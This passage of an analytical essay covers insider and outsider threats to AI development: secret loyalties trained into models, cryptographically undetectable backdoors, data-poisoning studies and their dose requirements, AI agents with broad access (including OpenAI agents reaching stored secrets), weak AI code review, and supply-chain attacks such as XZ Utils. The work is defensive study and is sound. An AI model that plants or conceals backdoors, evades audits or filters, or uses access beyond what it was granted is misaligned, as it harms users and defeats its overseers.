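Anthropic's deputy security chief replied that the company applied the same standard everywhere, including in cloud data centres, without exception. Another Anthropic employee argued that the May change had put the scenario out of scope, because people with authorised access at a cloud provider were also insiders. The critic answered that readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, perhaps 50 to 100 people, while the broader reading might cover 2,000 to 3,000. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access, but admitted not knowing why the footnote referred to access to "systems that process model weights" rather than to the weights. The employee offered to press for clearer wording, but the employee and the critic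 never agreed on whether Anthropic was in breach.

The text supports the critic's reading of the word, since the footnote is attached to the phrase "internal employees." Whether a cloud provider's staff could extract the weights is harder to settle. Another participant pointed to Amazon's Nitro system, which Amazon designed so that none of its own staff can read customers' data. An outside security firm found no gaps in it. The critic replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections.

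A larger group is riskier even if nearly everyone in it is honest. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming untrustworthy in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 1% in a group of 100 and 22% in a group of 2,500.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July is more ambitious about insiders, but only once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Developers should then be able to argue that even malicious insiders with "maximal levels of access" could not do significantly more to cause a catastrophe, including by modifying models without permission. Anthropic presents this as a recommendation for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following it alone. It would hold itself to something similar if it had a clear lead, or if its competitors had strong safety measures too.

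Anthropic plans to have central records in place by January 2027, which should help it catch both human and AI insiders. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) says that AI able to automate research is plausible as soon as early 2027, so this schedule leaves little or no margin.

### When the insider is the boss

Two-party approval works because the second person is free to refuse. An engineer can refuse a colleague fairly easily, but refusing the chief executive could get the engineer fired. If an executive can request a change and also order someone to approve it, one person's failure is enough to defeat the rule. At the illustrative rate of 1% per person a year, that executive alone adds more risk than ten ordinary members, who have a 0.43% chance of at least two failures in a year.

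Banerjee and Aarne expect the temptation to misuse access to grow if a company suddenly gets far ahead of its rivals. An executive who could secretly control a very capable model might use it to sway public debate and government policy, or send out agents to pursue the executive's personal interests. They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as examples of what powerful executives do without accountability.

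Volkswagen's emissions fraud is the closest parallel. The software in its diesel cars detected when a regulator was testing emissions and ran the engine more cleanly until the test was over. Volkswagen sold these cars for years while people inside the company knew about the software, and the fraud began to be exposed when outside researchers measured emissions on the road. A backdoored model that behaves well during safety tests would work the same way, but it would be much harder to inspect.

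The threat of prison deters some insiders. Banerjee and Aarne say that US law on economic espionage clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Other cases would probably fall under the main US computer crime law, but as far as they know no court has tested it against an employee who used legitimate access to subvert a model. An executive acting for personal gain could try to exploit that uncertainty.

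The industry-wide recommendations in Anthropic's policy call for controls or monitoring strong enough to restrict everyone "up to and including the company's CEO," along with its most privileged technical staff. But in most companies, whoever maintains those controls ultimately answers to the chief executive. A developer could instead have the approver report to the board or work for an outside organisation, or split a cryptographic key among several holders so that no single order is enough.

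### Secret loyalties

An insider with lasting influence over a model might make it quietly favour one person rather than break it, because a model that still works well would be much more useful to them. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, calls this a secret loyalty. The model advances the interests of a particular actor, such as an executive or a foreign state, and nobody has told its operators, auditors or users.

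Secret loyalties can be narrow or broad. A model with a narrow loyalty might insert a specific security hole whenever it sees a certain password. A model with a broad loyalty would look for chances to help its beneficiary in every conversation and decide for itself how to help. For example, it might tone down a damaging report about the beneficiary or recommend the beneficiary's company for a contract.

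*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that the threat is serious partly because researchers can already train secret loyalties into openly published models. Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models to favour a chosen beneficiary under specific conditions. Auditors with realistic access and information, who could only question the models, couldn't distinguish them from unaltered ones. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind to look for.

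The experiment showed that a determined insider could hide a narrow loyalty from this sort of audit, but not that anyone can yet build a model that schemes for its beneficiary in every situation.

The other evidence comes from Grok 4, a model already in public use. In July 2025 users found that it looked up Musk's opinions before answering some political questions, which shows that a company can release a model that defers to one person without telling its users. xAI called the behaviour unintended and said it had emerged from information the model had about who made it. If that's right, nobody planted the behaviour, so it isn't a secret loyalty in the paper's sense.

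A secret loyalty may be easier to detect than harmful aims that a model develops by accident, where testers may not know what to look for. A loyalty has a beneficiary, so testers can start with a list of people and organisations that had the means and the motive to plant it. They could ask the model to assess evidence of fraud by the developer's chief executive, then give it the same evidence about the head of an unrelated company. If the model consistently judges one of them more leniently over thousands of such pairs, something is wrong. Researchers could also look inside the model for signs that it gives one name special weight in its decisions.

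This approach seems promising against broad loyalties, which must affect the model's behaviour often to be of much use. It would probably miss a narrow loyalty that is triggered only by a password, and a capable model may detect that it is being tested. The tools used to monitor the model are vulnerable too. Bowers and colleagues (2026) found that 32 poisoned training examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier of the kind developers use to block harmful requests.

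The paper's research agenda includes building test models with known loyalties, trying existing detection methods on them, and protecting the monitors themselves. The word "addressable" expresses a hope for this work, since developers can't yet buy or build a test that would rule out such loyalties in a model.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Cryptographers have proved that testing alone cannot detect some backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagined a company that trains a classifier for a customer, such as a bank that wants to use it to approve or reject loan applications. The company wants a secret way to reverse any decision by slightly changing the application.

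Their construction uses digital signatures. The company creates a private and a public key, then trains an honest classifier, *h*. It treats each application, *x*, as having two parts. The main part, *m*, holds almost all the information. The other part, *s*, consists of details too small to affect an honest decision, such as the last digits of some long numbers. The backdoored classifier, *h*′, works like this:

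*h*′(*x*) = 1 − *h*(*x*) if *s* is a valid signature of *m*

*h*′(*x*) = *h*(*x*) otherwise

To reverse a decision, the company signs *m* with its private key and writes the signature into *s*. The two classifiers give the same answer on any application without a valid signature.

Suppose the bank's testers can run any application through both the backdoored classifier and the one without a backdoor. To find an application on which the answers differ, they would have to forge a valid signature without the private key. If forgery is infeasible, so is finding a difference. The backdoored classifier also scores as well as the other on any ordinary accuracy test. Even a tester who obtains one doctored application can't use it to make another.

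The change to the input can be tiny. A common type of signature is 512 bits long. A colour photo of one million pixels contains three million brightness values, so a signature could be stored by changing only the last bit of 512 values, without any viewer noticing.

The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. Few cryptographers doubt this, and much of the internet depends on it. The proof also assumes that the testers see only the classifier's answers. Someone who could read the whole program might notice that it was checking signatures.

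Goldwasser and her colleagues also found another way to plant a backdoor, which stays hidden even from someone who inspects the entire model and its training data. It works for certain simple models whose training begins with a large set of random numbers. The attacker hides a pattern in those numbers and then trains the model without further tampering. Telling the patterned numbers from truly random ones would require solving a mathematical problem that researchers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time.

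Neither result shows that every backdoor is undetectable. The construction that is undetectable even under full inspection applies to models far simpler than a modern chatbot, and reversing a yes-or-no decision is much easier than giving a chatbot a hidden aim. A customer can also defend against some backdoors without detecting them. Randomly altering the last digits of every application before the classifier processes it would destroy a signature hidden there. Taking the random numbers used in training from a source the attacker can't influence would also prevent the attacker from hiding a pattern in them.

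Still, the theorem means that inspecting the finished model, however thoroughly, doesn't make it safe to let anyone train it. An inspection can find some backdoors, but no general test can certify that none remain. The developer also has to control how the model is made, and the same small group holds that control.

### How small should the group be?

Shrinking the group also removes witnesses. Suppose each honest colleague who can see what the others are doing has a 5% chance of noticing a particular abuse and reporting it. The chance that somebody reports it is 37% with nine such colleagues and over 99% with 99. The second figure is too high, since people in large groups tend to assume that someone else has checked, but a larger group is still more likely to report the abuse.

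Each member of a small group also has more power. In a group of three, two people are a majority, and they may be close friends. If one of the three is ill and another is on holiday, the third can't get any change approved, and the company will be tempted to create an exception for emergencies. A dishonest member could then use the exception by waiting for an emergency or causing one.

A developer can avoid much of this trade-off by having different people make changes and monitor them. Ten employees might be able to alter the weights while 200 others can see each request, the reason given and who approved it. The 200 would not need access to the weights themselves. The approvers should also come from a different part of the company, so that they don't share a manager with the people making the requests.

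Letting more people see records of sensitive work is risky, because the records can be sensitive too. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to share its complete risk reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said it made the change because some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. Two hundred readers is still a lot, but they would be a weaker check if the company picked only those least likely to object.

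Witnesses also need a way to report what they see. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously and can choose among several recipients, including an executive who doesn't work under the officer in charge of the policy. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a member of the board. This requirement covers only complaints about that officer, although an employee with a complaint about the chief executive would need a board recipient at least as much.

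## What changes when AI systems write the code?

Access rules normally specify which people have access. But at the leading AI developers, AI agents now write most new code. These agents are models connected to tools that let them edit files, run programs and carry out long tasks by themselves, and they need login details and permissions to do so. A rule that lets only ten engineers change the training code may therefore also allow every agent those engineers use to change it.

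### How much of the code AI writes

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before the company released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI generated 75% of Google's new code by April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn and 25% in October 2024. Google's engineers still have to approve that code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

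Neither percentage shows who decided what the code should do. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development, but that people remained involved and the work as a whole had not sped up significantly.

A month later Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors. This account doesn't fully match the October report, but both describe AI working on the programs that produce the next model.

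*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help and succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. OpenAI says people are still central to the work.

Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. The research group METR got unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

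### Agents with access

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that models companies use internally often have access to training infrastructure, safety tests, weights and security controls. Outsiders have also had little chance to test the newest of these models. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it.

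Anthropic gives an example of this access. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time on the running jobs until it found the cause, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. But live training jobs are among the hardest things for a developer to protect, and Claude was testing settings on them faster than its supervisor could have followed in detail.

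When an agent works through an engineer's account, the logs attribute its actions to the engineer. Agents can also hand work to other agents. If ten engineers each run 20 agents, 200 agents also have access, but the access list still shows only the ten engineers. Some of these agents may run on another company's model. The Decoder mentions a Business Insider report that some Google DeepMind employees may use Claude Code, whose model and prompt Anthropic can change without asking Google.

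International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reported that in 2026 OpenAI's agents reached hundreds of stored secrets (typically passwords and keys programs use to log in to one another) in the company's own systems. In a statement in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), OpenAI admitted that it had responded inadequately to earlier warnings and said it had reviewed the incident with outside advisers under its Safety and Security Committee.

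Regulators have begun to treat models as possible insiders. Delaney and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to protect against insider threats, explicitly including theft and sabotage by models. Laws in California and New York require developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but the laws set no minimum standard.

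### More code than anyone can read

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the official version as in 2024. Anthropic warns that counting lines overstates the gain in productivity. The count is a better measure of reviewers' workload, because they have to read each line whether or not it was worth writing. If an engineer spent an hour a day reading colleagues' changes in 2024, reading eight times as much code at the same speed would take a full eight-hour workday.

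The developer can then let changes queue up or let people read less carefully. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, describes review as the next bottleneck, and Anthropic expects review to become one if its staff can't keep up with Claude. A bottleneck is annoying, but people are still reading the code, which is better for security than a queue that moves quickly because they have stopped.

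Reviewers tend to look less hard when they rarely find anything wrong, so better coding agents make careless review more likely. Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier, although another copy of Claude judged the results. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) lists the habit of trusting automated work among the ways a developer could gradually lose control of its own code.

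The person directing an AI agent may not understand the code change it makes. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." This is a single anecdote, but it matters for two-party approval, because the reviewer may be the only person who has thought about a change if an agent wrote it, while a change written by a person has had to be thought about by both its author and its reviewer.

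An engineer can also satisfy the two-party rule without involving anyone else if the system records an AI agent as the author of a change. The engineer who instructed the agent then technically counts as a second party and can approve the result. A dishonest engineer could tell an agent to alter the scoring rule used in training, then approve the change. To prevent this, the developer has to count an agent and the person directing it as one party.

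### Can AI review the code instead?

An AI reviewer can read every line of code, however many there are. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer now checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge it. When the company tested the reviewer on old code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that had got past very good engineers and caused incidents on the claude.ai website.

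But people had written that code, and the bugs were accidents, so the test doesn't show how well Claude spots the mistakes it tends to make. If a model writes insecure code because it doesn't recognise a certain weakness, a second copy probably won't recognise it either. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 changes contain a serious flaw. A reviewer who catches 80% of them misses two, while a copy of the author that catches only 20% misses eight, and adding a third copy may barely help.

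A secret loyalty would be worse than a blind spot, because every copy of the model would share it and the reviewer might approve harmful changes on purpose. A reviewer model from another company should share fewer faults with the model that writes the code, although it may still share some because companies train their models on much of the same public text. Anyone who can edit the reviewer's prompt or settings can make it more lenient, so the prompt and settings need the same protection as the code it reviews.

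AI review therefore works best as an addition to human review. It can remove many ordinary bugs before a person reviews the code, leaving them more time to consider whether the change should be made at all.

### Accounts and permissions for agents

Much of the remedy is ordinary computer security, applied to AI agents as well as staff. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders from industry, government and other organisations ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among the paper's priorities. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents, but the recommendation is not unusual.

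Suppose an engineer asks an agent to fix a bug in the program that loads training data. The agent should log in with its own account, linked to the engineer's. If it starts a second agent, that agent should also have its own account, linked to the first agent's. Investigators can then tell which person or agent made each change, and the security team can shut down one agent without locking out the engineer. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) includes traceable identity, least privilege and human oversight among its ten principles for managing agents.

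For this job, the agent might get permission for two hours to read the loading program, run it on sample data and propose a change. It wouldn't be able to open the checkpoint store or the scoring code, even if the engineer could. A confused or compromised agent could then do only limited damage.

Narrow permissions can slow an agent's work. Claude could not have found the faulty setting so quickly if it had needed a new approval for every training job. Delaney and colleagues expect agents that automate research to need extensive access to code, training infrastructure and computing power, so developers will be under constant pressure to loosen the limits. They could often compromise by letting an agent read widely but change only copies. Under that arrangement, Claude could have read the records of all the crashing jobs, tested settings on copies of a few and left an engineer to apply the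 fix.

Expiry times also help because monitoring takes time. Carlucci and colleagues, who pieced together a typical developer's controls from public documents, question whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay is fast enough to keep up with agents. A developer could hold sensitive changes for an hour before they take effect to give monitors time to raise an alarm.

### What people should still approve

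No agent should be able to approve its own changes, and approval from another copy of the same model shouldn't be enough for sensitive changes. Any edit to the training code, the weights or the permission system should require human approval. The permission system is included because an agent that could edit it could give itself permission to do everything else.

Limiting the list of protected areas makes careful review feasible. If agents propose 1,000 changes a week and each takes ten minutes to read, reading them all takes 167 hours, which is more than four full-time reviewers can do in a week. If only 20 of the changes touch the three protected areas, one reviewer could spend an hour on each and finish in half a week. The weak point is sorting the changes, because training code depends on shared libraries and configuration files, and a change to one of those can affect training while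 looking like routine maintenance. The protected list has to include these libraries and files, which makes it longer.

Permissions can also grow through a series of small, reasonable exceptions. Carlucci and colleagues note that code review examines each change separately and may miss their combined effect. In the public documents they studied, they could identify the controls that enforce access rules but not who writes the rules. They also found that someone had the authority to expand a model's deployment, but they found no one with matching authority to reduce it. Developers may have people in these roles without saying so. If they don't, agents' permissions will probably only grow. One remedy is to cancel all permissions every few months and make each team justify the ones it wants back.

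In 2024, international scientists including Turing Award winners proposed that no AI system should be able to improve itself or another AI system without explicit human approval and assistance. But as *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) acknowledges, it remains unclear what makes approval meaningful. An engineer can explicitly approve 5,000 lines of code without reading them. A stricter test would require the engineer to explain how the change affects the next model. That would fit the paper's first recommendation, that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even as they automate the work.

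Developers could measure whether their oversight is keeping pace with automated research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data may not show this, and they propose metrics to track it. Anthropic has begun to report on three things, including oversight of agents, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and it plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures.

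A simple measure would be how long approvers spend on each change relative to its length. More directly, the developer could add harmless but clearly faulty changes to the queue, as airports do with fake weapons in luggage, and count how many the reviewers approve. If they approved three in ten, the developer would have to give them fewer changes to read, even if that slowed the agents down.

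## Can the system be altered by someone with no right to edit it?

Even if a developer enforces its access rules perfectly, an attacker doesn't need an account to plant something harmful in the material that goes into its AI system. Strangers write much of the training text and maintain packages that the developer's software relies on, and the developer's own staff and programs bring both in.

Attackers can also influence a finished model through what it reads while working. An agent that searches the web might open a page with hidden instructions and follow them, an attack called indirect prompt injection. This leaves the weights unchanged, so the effect usually ends with the session. Data poisoning lasts longer and can affect everyone who uses the model because it changes the weights.

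### How much poison does it take?

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of a model's training data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, even 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of typical length. Larger models train on more text, so attacks seemed likely to get harder as models grew.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

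The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. One likely reason the attack still worked is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution.

If the number of documents needed is almost constant, attacks get easier as models grow, because a bigger dataset has more places to hide the same 250 documents. In the 32 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V4, they would amount to about one token in 76 million. This is an extrapolation, since the largest dataset in the experiments was less than a hundredth of that size.

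The implanted behaviour, writing gibberish, was also about as simple as possible. It is a nuisance, but it doesn't serve anyone's hidden aims. Souly and colleagues also taught a model to switch from English to German in response to a trigger and, in separate fine-tuning experiments, to comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In the fine-tuning experiments, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

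More complicated behaviour may take more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to fine-tune a small model so that a trigger would make it secretly call a tool. None worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where 750 was almost half the data, and success became common only at about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports the same pattern in reinforcement learning. Developers therefore can't count on clean data to dilute such poison.

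### Getting planted text into the training data

An outsider can publish anything but can't choose which pages a developer collects or keeps. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments on web pages. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies many training datasets, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments with poisoned ones in the saved copies and ran those through the software that extracts and filters text for an open model. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and the filters kept 5.5% of those. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

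0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training data. That would be hopeless by hand but feasible with software that posts comments automatically. The real figure could be quite different, since the team tested only one set of filters and posted nothing on live websites, some of which would have blocked a bot. Online advertisements turned out to be useless for this attack, because Common Crawl saves each page before its ads load.

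Some opponents of AI are already trying to spoil training data. Poison Fountain, one of their tools, generates plausible text and code with deliberate errors, which website owners can serve to AI companies' crawlers. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found errors in 66.5% of the Poison Fountain code they checked by hand. Yet 93.6% of the tool's code passed a public set of filters for training data, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. The filters test whether a file looks like normal code but don't test whether it does what it should.

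In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl saved 564 different documents from three sites running such tools. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain, and the rest came from "tarpits", which trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. One tarpit page from 2025 also ended up in FineWeb, a popular training dataset. So planted text can reach training datasets, but these amounts are tiny, and nobody has shown that they changed a model.

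### Does the poison survive later training?

After pretraining a model on web text, a developer trains it further on selected conversations and tasks. This second stage, post-training, might remove a backdoor, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether realistic post-training would.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for three small models, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make an agent download a script from the attacker's website and run it. The attacker could replace that script at any time, so the same command could be used for different attacks.

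The researchers tried two triggers and gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt. The table shows how often at least one attempt produced the malicious command.

| Model size | File path containing "anthropic" | Rare string of symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The file path is the more worrying trigger because it could appear on a target's computer without the attacker putting it there. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents almost never issued the command, and they scored as well as unpoisoned agents on ordinary tests.

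The most effective poison was plain prose that stated the rule as a fact, for example in a note about a routine software fix. With the file path as the trigger, this succeeded on 92.7% of prompts in the largest model, while fake conversations that demonstrated the behaviour succeeded on only 3.2%. Ordinary prose is also harder to spot when filtering data.

But 0.1% of this training data was about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the rare string, the attack worked on just 1.4% of prompts. The agents also had to learn only one fixed command, which is much easier than learning to write a different security hole for each program.

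Other experiments suggest that later training can remove much of the poison's effect. Graf and colleagues planted comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In their largest model, the poison increased the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points after pretraining, but by only 2.6 points after clean fine-tuning. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean training on human preferences switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning, whereas the same kind of training barely affected the backdoors in Hu and colleagues' agents. The results on model size also conflict, with larger models keeping more of the malicious command but less of the bias towards a company. A developer can't yet predict which kinds of poison its later training will remove, so it shouldn't rely on that training for protection.

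### Poisoning private data

Outsiders can try to influence pretraining data, but Banerjee notes that most post-training data is private, so poisoning it usually takes an insider. An insider can also study the developer's filters and write poisoned data that passes them. The insider doesn't have to be an employee, because developers also buy data from contractors and use other models to generate it.

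In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) made poison of this kind that looks harmless. They told one model, the teacher, to love a target such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom while answering everyday questions briefly. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or showed detectable fondness for it. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise. One answer in the pro-UK set described an API as "A software intermediary." Other models trained on these answers usually picked up the teacher's preference, even if they were made by a different company.

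None of the main filters caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the pro-Reagan data, then asked it to name its favourites in various categories. It named Reagan 80% of the time when they had removed a random tenth of the examples before training. It still named him 64% of the time when a model told exactly how the attack worked had chosen the examples to remove, and 60% when another model had reworded every answer. The researchers don't know how the preference passes to the model, but they suspect that models associate subtle patterns of wording with the target.

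A fondness for Reagan is very different from a secret loyalty that a model acts on. The attack also depends on the percentage of poisoned data, unlike the one Souly and colleagues tested. A mix of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as a mix twice that size with the same 40% poisoned, and most of the datasets contained only poisoned examples. The attack is therefore feasible for a contractor who supplies a whole dataset, but not for an outsider with a few hundred web pages.

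Inductive backdoors are another way to hide poison. Banerjee describes an experiment by researchers at Truthful AI and the MATS training programme, who fine-tuned a model on 90 facts that fit Adolf Hitler, such as a love of Wagner's music. No single fact would identify Hitler, but the model inferred the connection and adopted his persona. They also trained a model to behave like the good robot in the second *Terminator* film. When they told it that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the evil robot's goals. The training data contained no example of that behaviour, so a filter looking for a trigger paired with a harmful response would have found nothing.

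This kind of poison may be easier to catch than the kind Draganov and colleagues made. When they told a model what to look for, it flagged all of the Hitler examples and almost nothing else, though a real defender wouldn't know what to tell it.

### Has anyone poisoned a real product?

Banerjee and Aarne state as fact that Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous researcher known for defeating models' safeguards, backdoored DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 by placing text in public code repositories. Their only source is *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), a post that Pliny co-wrote. According to the post, R1 dropped its safeguards when a user told it to research Pliny's writing about "liberating" AI models and then liberate itself. The post says R1 did this without internet access and concludes that it must have been trained on Pliny's public collection of jailbreaks.

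That is possible, but the post offers little evidence beyond the prompt's success. It doesn't report whether the same prompt worked with someone else's name, whether anyone found Pliny's text in the training data, or what DeepSeek said about it. The prompt also tells the model to imitate a jailbroken one, and that instruction might have worked even on a model that had never seen the collection.

Pliny also used text planted online to jailbreak Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max. Some observers described that as data poisoning too, but a security researcher quoted by The Stack called it indirect prompt injection, because the model found the text with its search tool.

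Banerjee's essay uses a different example, Grok 4. Typing "!Pliny" was enough to remove its safeguards. Banerjee attributes this to training on X posts full of Pliny's jailbreaks, but calls the effect inadvertent and knows of no evidence that Pliny deliberately poisoned public data.

The most often cited political case is Russia's Pravda network, about 150 websites that have published millions of articles. Banerjee found no good evidence that the network had changed any model through its training data. In a preliminary study, only 5% of chatbot answers repeated disinformation, and the researchers attributed those cases mainly to a lack of reliable sources on obscure topics. The evidence is therefore much stronger from laboratories than from real products, though a successful backdoor is the kind of attack that would go unnoticed.

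### Defending the training data

If a few hundred poisoned documents are enough to compromise a model, filters have to be nearly perfect. Suppose an attacker gets 25,000 poisoned documents into the data a developer collects. The filter would have to remove more than 99.6% of them to leave fewer than 100, a number that was too small to work in Souly and colleagues' tests.

Current filters are far from that. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones. Most of the filters found none of the poisoned examples, and the best missed more than half. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports better results for datasets of captioned images. Its filter looks for patterns shared by a group of examples. It weakened many attacks, but the paper calls it "a useful defense, not a guarantee".

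Developers can also have a model rewrite the training text. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this destroyed unnatural poison, such as strings meant to trigger gibberish, but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims, probably because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

A developer can rely less on filters if it knows where its data came from. Graf and colleagues suggest removing readers' comments before training, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post anonymously, and checking whether text suddenly appeared between two copies of a page. These ideas seem sensible and easy to carry out, but the team didn't test them. Chaudhuri and colleagues argue for also recording every later change to a dataset, including relabelling and adding model-generated text. Such records would help trace poisoned data once someone discovers it, but they can't show that data from a trusted source is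 true.

The developer can then test the finished model. Direct questions revealed something odd in Draganov and colleagues' pro-Reagan models every time, but they also raised suspicions about a clean model about 30% of the time. The test worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Banerjee suggests running all the training data back through the model and watching for bad behaviour, which could reveal a backdoor and its trigger. This would be expensive and would probably miss the *Terminator* backdoor, whose trigger need not appear in the data.

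If a test finds a backdoor, the developer may have to retrain the model. According to *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), nobody yet knows how to remove learned backdoors effectively from models already in use.

Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect. Whatever the trigger, their malicious command had to run on somebody's computer, so a simple rule there could block it or require a person to confirm it. Such checks are probably the best defence against obviously dangerous actions, but they won't help much if the backdoored model writes slightly insecure code, since the user asked it to write code.

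### Software written by strangers

AI developers also bring in outside code. A package that a program needs is called a dependency, and it often has dependencies of its own. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, some programs affected by a serious flaw in Log4j, a common logging package, were as many as twelve layers of dependencies removed from it. The developers of those programs may never have heard of Log4j.

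The XZ Utils attack of 2024 showed how patient an attacker can be. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. A volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it almost alone for years. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful improvements. Other accounts, now widely thought to be fake, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. Jia Tan eventually gained the right to publish new versions, and in February 2024 published one containing a backdoor.

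On some systems, the backdoor would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands through SSH, the program administrators use to log in remotely. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins took about half a second longer than usual, traced the delay to XZ Utils and reported the backdoor on 29 March. By then the backdoored version had reached mainly test editions of Linux. Every access rule had worked as intended, because Jia Tan had permission to make the changes.

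A similar attack reached OpenAI in May 2026. Attackers published 84 malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a popular set of tools for building web applications, and infected the devices of two OpenAI employees. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI said the malware had gained unauthorized access to "a limited subset of internal source code repositories" that the two employees could use, and had tried to steal credentials from them. It stole a small amount of credential material. OpenAI said the attackers had not altered its production systems or intellectual property.

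Outsiders with no accounts at OpenAI gained access to some of its private code through a software package they had tampered with. They apparently changed nothing, but an attacker trying to change the code would start with stolen credentials.

Developers have several defences against bad dependencies:

- **Pinning.** The developer records the exact version and hash of each package, and its computers refuse anything else. This blocks surprise updates but not a version that was already malicious when the developer pinned it.
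- **Waiting.** The developer avoids new versions for a few weeks, in the hope that someone else finds the problem first. Two weeks would have been too short for XZ Utils, whose backdoor was public for about five. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so those need an exception.
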